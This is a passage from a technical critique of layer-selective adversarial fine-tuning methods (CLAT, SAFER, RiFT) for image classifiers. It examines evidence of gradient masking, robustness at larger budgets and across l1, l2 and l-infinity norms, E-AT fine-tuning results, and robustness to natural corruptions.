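ViT-S fails this test. After SAFER, its accuracy was 68.9% under white-box PGD, but 68.5%, 68.4% and 64.2% under PGD perturbations made for Swin-B, DeiT-Tiny and DeiT-S. The first two differences are too small to matter, but the 4.7-point difference for DeiT-S means that a perturbation made for another network did more damage than one made for ViT-S itself. Gopal and colleagues' table therefore contains evidence of the masking that they say is absent. SAFER's lead over SAM in ViT-S is 5.2 points with perturbations from DeiT-S, compared with 16.8 under white-box PGD.

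In CLAT's transfer results on CIFAR-10, the four baseline networks had 62% to 75% accuracy under transferred PGD but only 43% to 55% under transferred AutoAttack. One would expect higher accuracy under AutoAttack, because its standard code leaves an image unchanged if none of its four attacks fools the source network, whereas PGD perturbs every image.

AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the source model, ResNet-50, from 81.4% to 46.2%, so it could produce perturbed versions of only about 35% of the test images. The accuracy of the victim model, DenseNet-121, fell by 26 points, from 80.1% to 54.2%. For a drop that large, nearly three quarters of the perturbed images would have had to fool DenseNet-121 too. PGD perturbed all the images but lowered DenseNet-121's accuracy by only 5 points.

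Perhaps Gopal and colleagues ran Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, directly on the victim. It counts as a black-box attack because it uses only a network's outputs, not its weights. That would explain the low accuracies, but the check could then never detect masking, because accuracy under Square Attack alone can't be lower than under all of AutoAttack.

Under these attacks, CLAT beat the baseline by 2.5 to 4.5 points, slightly more than under white-box AutoAttack. The tables don't show whether the network used to generate the perturbations changed along with the network being attacked. If it did, some of the difference may arise because perturbations generated on CLAT networks are less effective.

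A more informative transfer test would generate perturbations on the same network's checkpoint from just before layer-selective fine-tuning. SAFER changes two layers at a time, so the old and new networks share most of their weights, and perturbations should transfer well between them. Zhang and colleagues' attack on the CrossMax defence worked in a similar way.

### Larger budgets

Gopal and colleagues report that CLAT's accuracy under PGD stays above the baseline across a range of attack budgets. They infer that CLAT does not overfit to the budget used in training.

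The table shows the SAFER appendix's figures for accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20, for networks trained with a budget of 0.03. The largest test budget is 0.07, or about 18/255.

| Network and training | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny, SAM | 54.5% | 47.2% | 40.3% |
| DeiT-Tiny, SAFER | 68.5% | 53.8% | 50.2% |
| ViT-S, SAM | 52.1% | 46.3% | 41.8% |
| ViT-S, SAFER | 68.9% | 54.9% | 51.8% |

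SAFER's lead is largest at the training budget of 0.03. On DeiT-Tiny, it falls from 14.1 points there to 6.6 at 0.05, then rises to 9.9 at 0.07. A generally more robust network should not lose half its lead after such a small increase in the budget, so part of the lead at 0.03 seems specific to the training attack. This fits the AutoAttack results.

Accuracy after SAFER also falls steeply between budgets of 0.03 and 0.05 and then flattens. The three budgets tested, which go up to 0.07, are not enough to tell whether that matters, but very large budgets would show it. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing (10%). If accuracy under PGD levels off well above 10% as the budget rises toward 0.5, the attack is failing and the network isn't really robust.

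### Other norms

The l-infinity norm limits the largest change to any single pixel value, the l2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the l1 norm limits the sum of the absolute changes. With an l1 budget of 12 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn four black pixels in a color image white and leave the rest alone. Training against l-infinity attacks of 8/255 doesn't include such changes, because no pixel value can change by more than 8/255.

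The CLAT and SAFER papers each include one l2 test, which uses PGD with a stated budget of 0.03. In these tests, CLAT raised accuracy from 61.8% to 63.7% for DenseNet-121 and from 60.3% to 61.7% for WideResNet-34-10. SAFER raised it from 56.8% to 69.1% for DeiT-Tiny and from 56.1% to 70.2% for ViT-S. Neither paper tests l1 attacks.

The stated budget, a Euclidean length of 0.03, is probably wrong. A change of that length can't alter any single value by more than 0.03, so the training attack already covered all such changes. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it moves each value by 0.03/√3,072, or about 0.14 on the scale from 0 to 255. This should hardly affect an adversarially trained network, yet the accuracy of the WideResNet-34-10 baseline drops from 87.4% to 60.3%.

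A drop of that size is typical for an l2 budget of 0.5, the usual choice for CIFAR-10. If the tests used a budget close to that, CLAT's small gains carry over to a second norm. SAFER's gains are harder to interpret because they again rely on PGD results for the two networks where PGD seems least reliable.

### How far a few epochs on the whole network can go

Short fine-tuning can produce much larger changes across norms when it trains every layer. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, started from networks that were robust to attacks in one norm and trained them briefly against several. Their method, E-AT, uses either an l1 or an l-infinity attack on each batch. It chooses l1 with probability

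e₁ / (e₁ + e∞),

where e₁ and e∞ are the network's recent error rates under the two attacks. With error rates of 92% and 52%, for example, it would choose l1 for 64% of the batches, so the weaker side gets more training.

E-AT trains on l1 and l-infinity attacks but leaves out l2 attacks, because robustness to the first two should cover them. In a linear classifier, a change δ moves the score by w · δ. If no l1 change δ₁ or l-infinity change δ∞ within budget can reverse the decision, then no mixture tδ₁ + (1 − t)δ∞ can, because the mixture moves the score by a weighted average of the two shifts. With an l1 budget of 12 and an l-infinity budget of 8/255, these mixtures include every l2 change up to a length of about √(12 × 8/255), or 0.61, which is more than the usual l2 budget of 0.5. Real networks aren't linear, but the result held approximately in the E-AT experiments.

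The table gives accuracies for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, measured with the two PGD versions from AutoAttack. "All three" counts only images the network classifies correctly under the attacks in every norm.

| Test | l-infinity training only | After 3 epochs of E-AT | E-AT from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.7% | 82.7% | 81.9% |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 48.1% | 44.3% | 43.0% |
| l2, 0.5 | 59.8% | 68.1% | 66.4% |
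| l1, 12 | 7.7% | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| All three | 7.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

Three epochs of fine-tuning did almost as well as full training against both attacks. On ImageNet, one epoch was enough for a similar effect. A robust DeiT-S's accuracy under attack rose from 3.1% to 24.8% at an l1 budget of 255 and fell by about 3 points at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. The starting network had to be robust already. Croce and Hein found that fine-tuning a naturally trained network this way gave poor robustness and low clean accuracy.

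A model tuned against a new type of attack loses some of the robustness it already had. Tuning a WideResNet-70-16 against l1 attacks alone raised its accuracy under those attacks from 8.1% to 70.2%, but lowered its accuracy under l-infinity attacks from 65.6% to 33.9%.

The gains from layer selection are small compared with the networks' remaining weakness to attacks not used in training. The l-infinity columns of the CLAT and SAFER tables show gains of a few points, which are hard to achieve, against the kind of attack the networks were already trained on. Under attacks in a norm not used in training, an l-infinity-trained ResNet-18 starts at 7.7% accuracy, a problem neither CLAT nor SAFER addresses.

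It is an open question whether tuning a few layers would be enough for such a transfer. One could test this by running E-AT with all but the selected layers frozen, then comparing the result with tuning random layers and tuning the full network. It would also help to rank the layers under l1 attacks first. PGD and AutoAttack gave CLAT the same five critical layers in DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, but both attacks used the same norm and budget, so their agreement is little evidence that the ranking would hold under l1.

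### Attacks without a norm limit

Some attacks don't limit the size of the change. StAdv shifts pixels slightly instead of recolouring them, and Pixle rearranges them. CLAT raised accuracy against these attacks by 0.9 to 2.2 points in DenseNet-121 and WideResNet-34-10, but accuracy under Pixle was still only 12.6% and 11.4%, hardly better than guessing. SAFER raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.5 points under StAdv, to about 24%, and by around 1.5 points under a pixel attack, to less than 10%.

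CLAT's StAdv figures may also contain a copying error. The baseline accuracies under StAdv are 48.50% for DenseNet-121 and 45.15% for WideResNet-34-10. Adding CLAT's reported gains under FAB to the FAB baselines gives the same two numbers. If someone copied the StAdv baselines from the wrong cells, the gains calculated from them are wrong too.

Croce and Hein tested eight attacks not used in training, including adversarial patches, frames around the image, and fog and snow chosen to do as much harm as possible. A WideResNet-28-10 trained against l-infinity attacks averaged 30.5% accuracy across the eight, but it classified only 2.0% of images correctly under all of them. Training the network from scratch with E-AT raised these figures to 40.4% and 15.9%. Broader training therefore helped against unfamiliar attacks, but an attacker who can choose among them could still fool the network on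 most images.

### Natural corruptions

RiFT, which trains the least critical layer on clean images, has the best evidence of any layer-selective method on noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions. Zhu and colleagues tested it with 15 types of corruption. Averaged over three networks, accuracy on corrupted images rose by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.8 points on both CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

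The choice of layer had little effect on these gains. In the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning all the layers on clean images raised accuracy on corrupted images from 73.6% to 75.5%, while fine-tuning only the least critical layer raised it to 75.7%. The choice did matter for adversarial robustness, which fell by a percentage point when all the layers were fine-tuned.

The gains on corrupted images also follow clean accuracy closely. The ResNet-18's accuracy was 7.9 points lower on corrupted images than on clean ones before RiFT, and 7.8 points lower afterwards. This gap changed by at most 0.6 points in each of the nine combinations of network and dataset. RiFT thus makes the network better at classifying images in general, but corruption still lowers its accuracy by about as much as before. In the transformers that Li and colleagues fine-tuned, accuracy on images with a changed style also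 closely tracked clean accuracy, but adversarial robustness did not. They suggest that different mechanisms underlie the two kinds of robustness.

But adversarial training of the whole network can change the relationship between clean and corrupted accuracy. In Croce and Hein's tests, a naturally trained WideResNet-28-10 scored 94.4% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 71.6% on corrupted ones, while the version trained against l-infinity attacks scored 81.9% and 72.6%. CLAT and SAFER continue from adversarial training and also raise clean accuracy, so they would probably help with corrupted images, but neither paper reports such a test.
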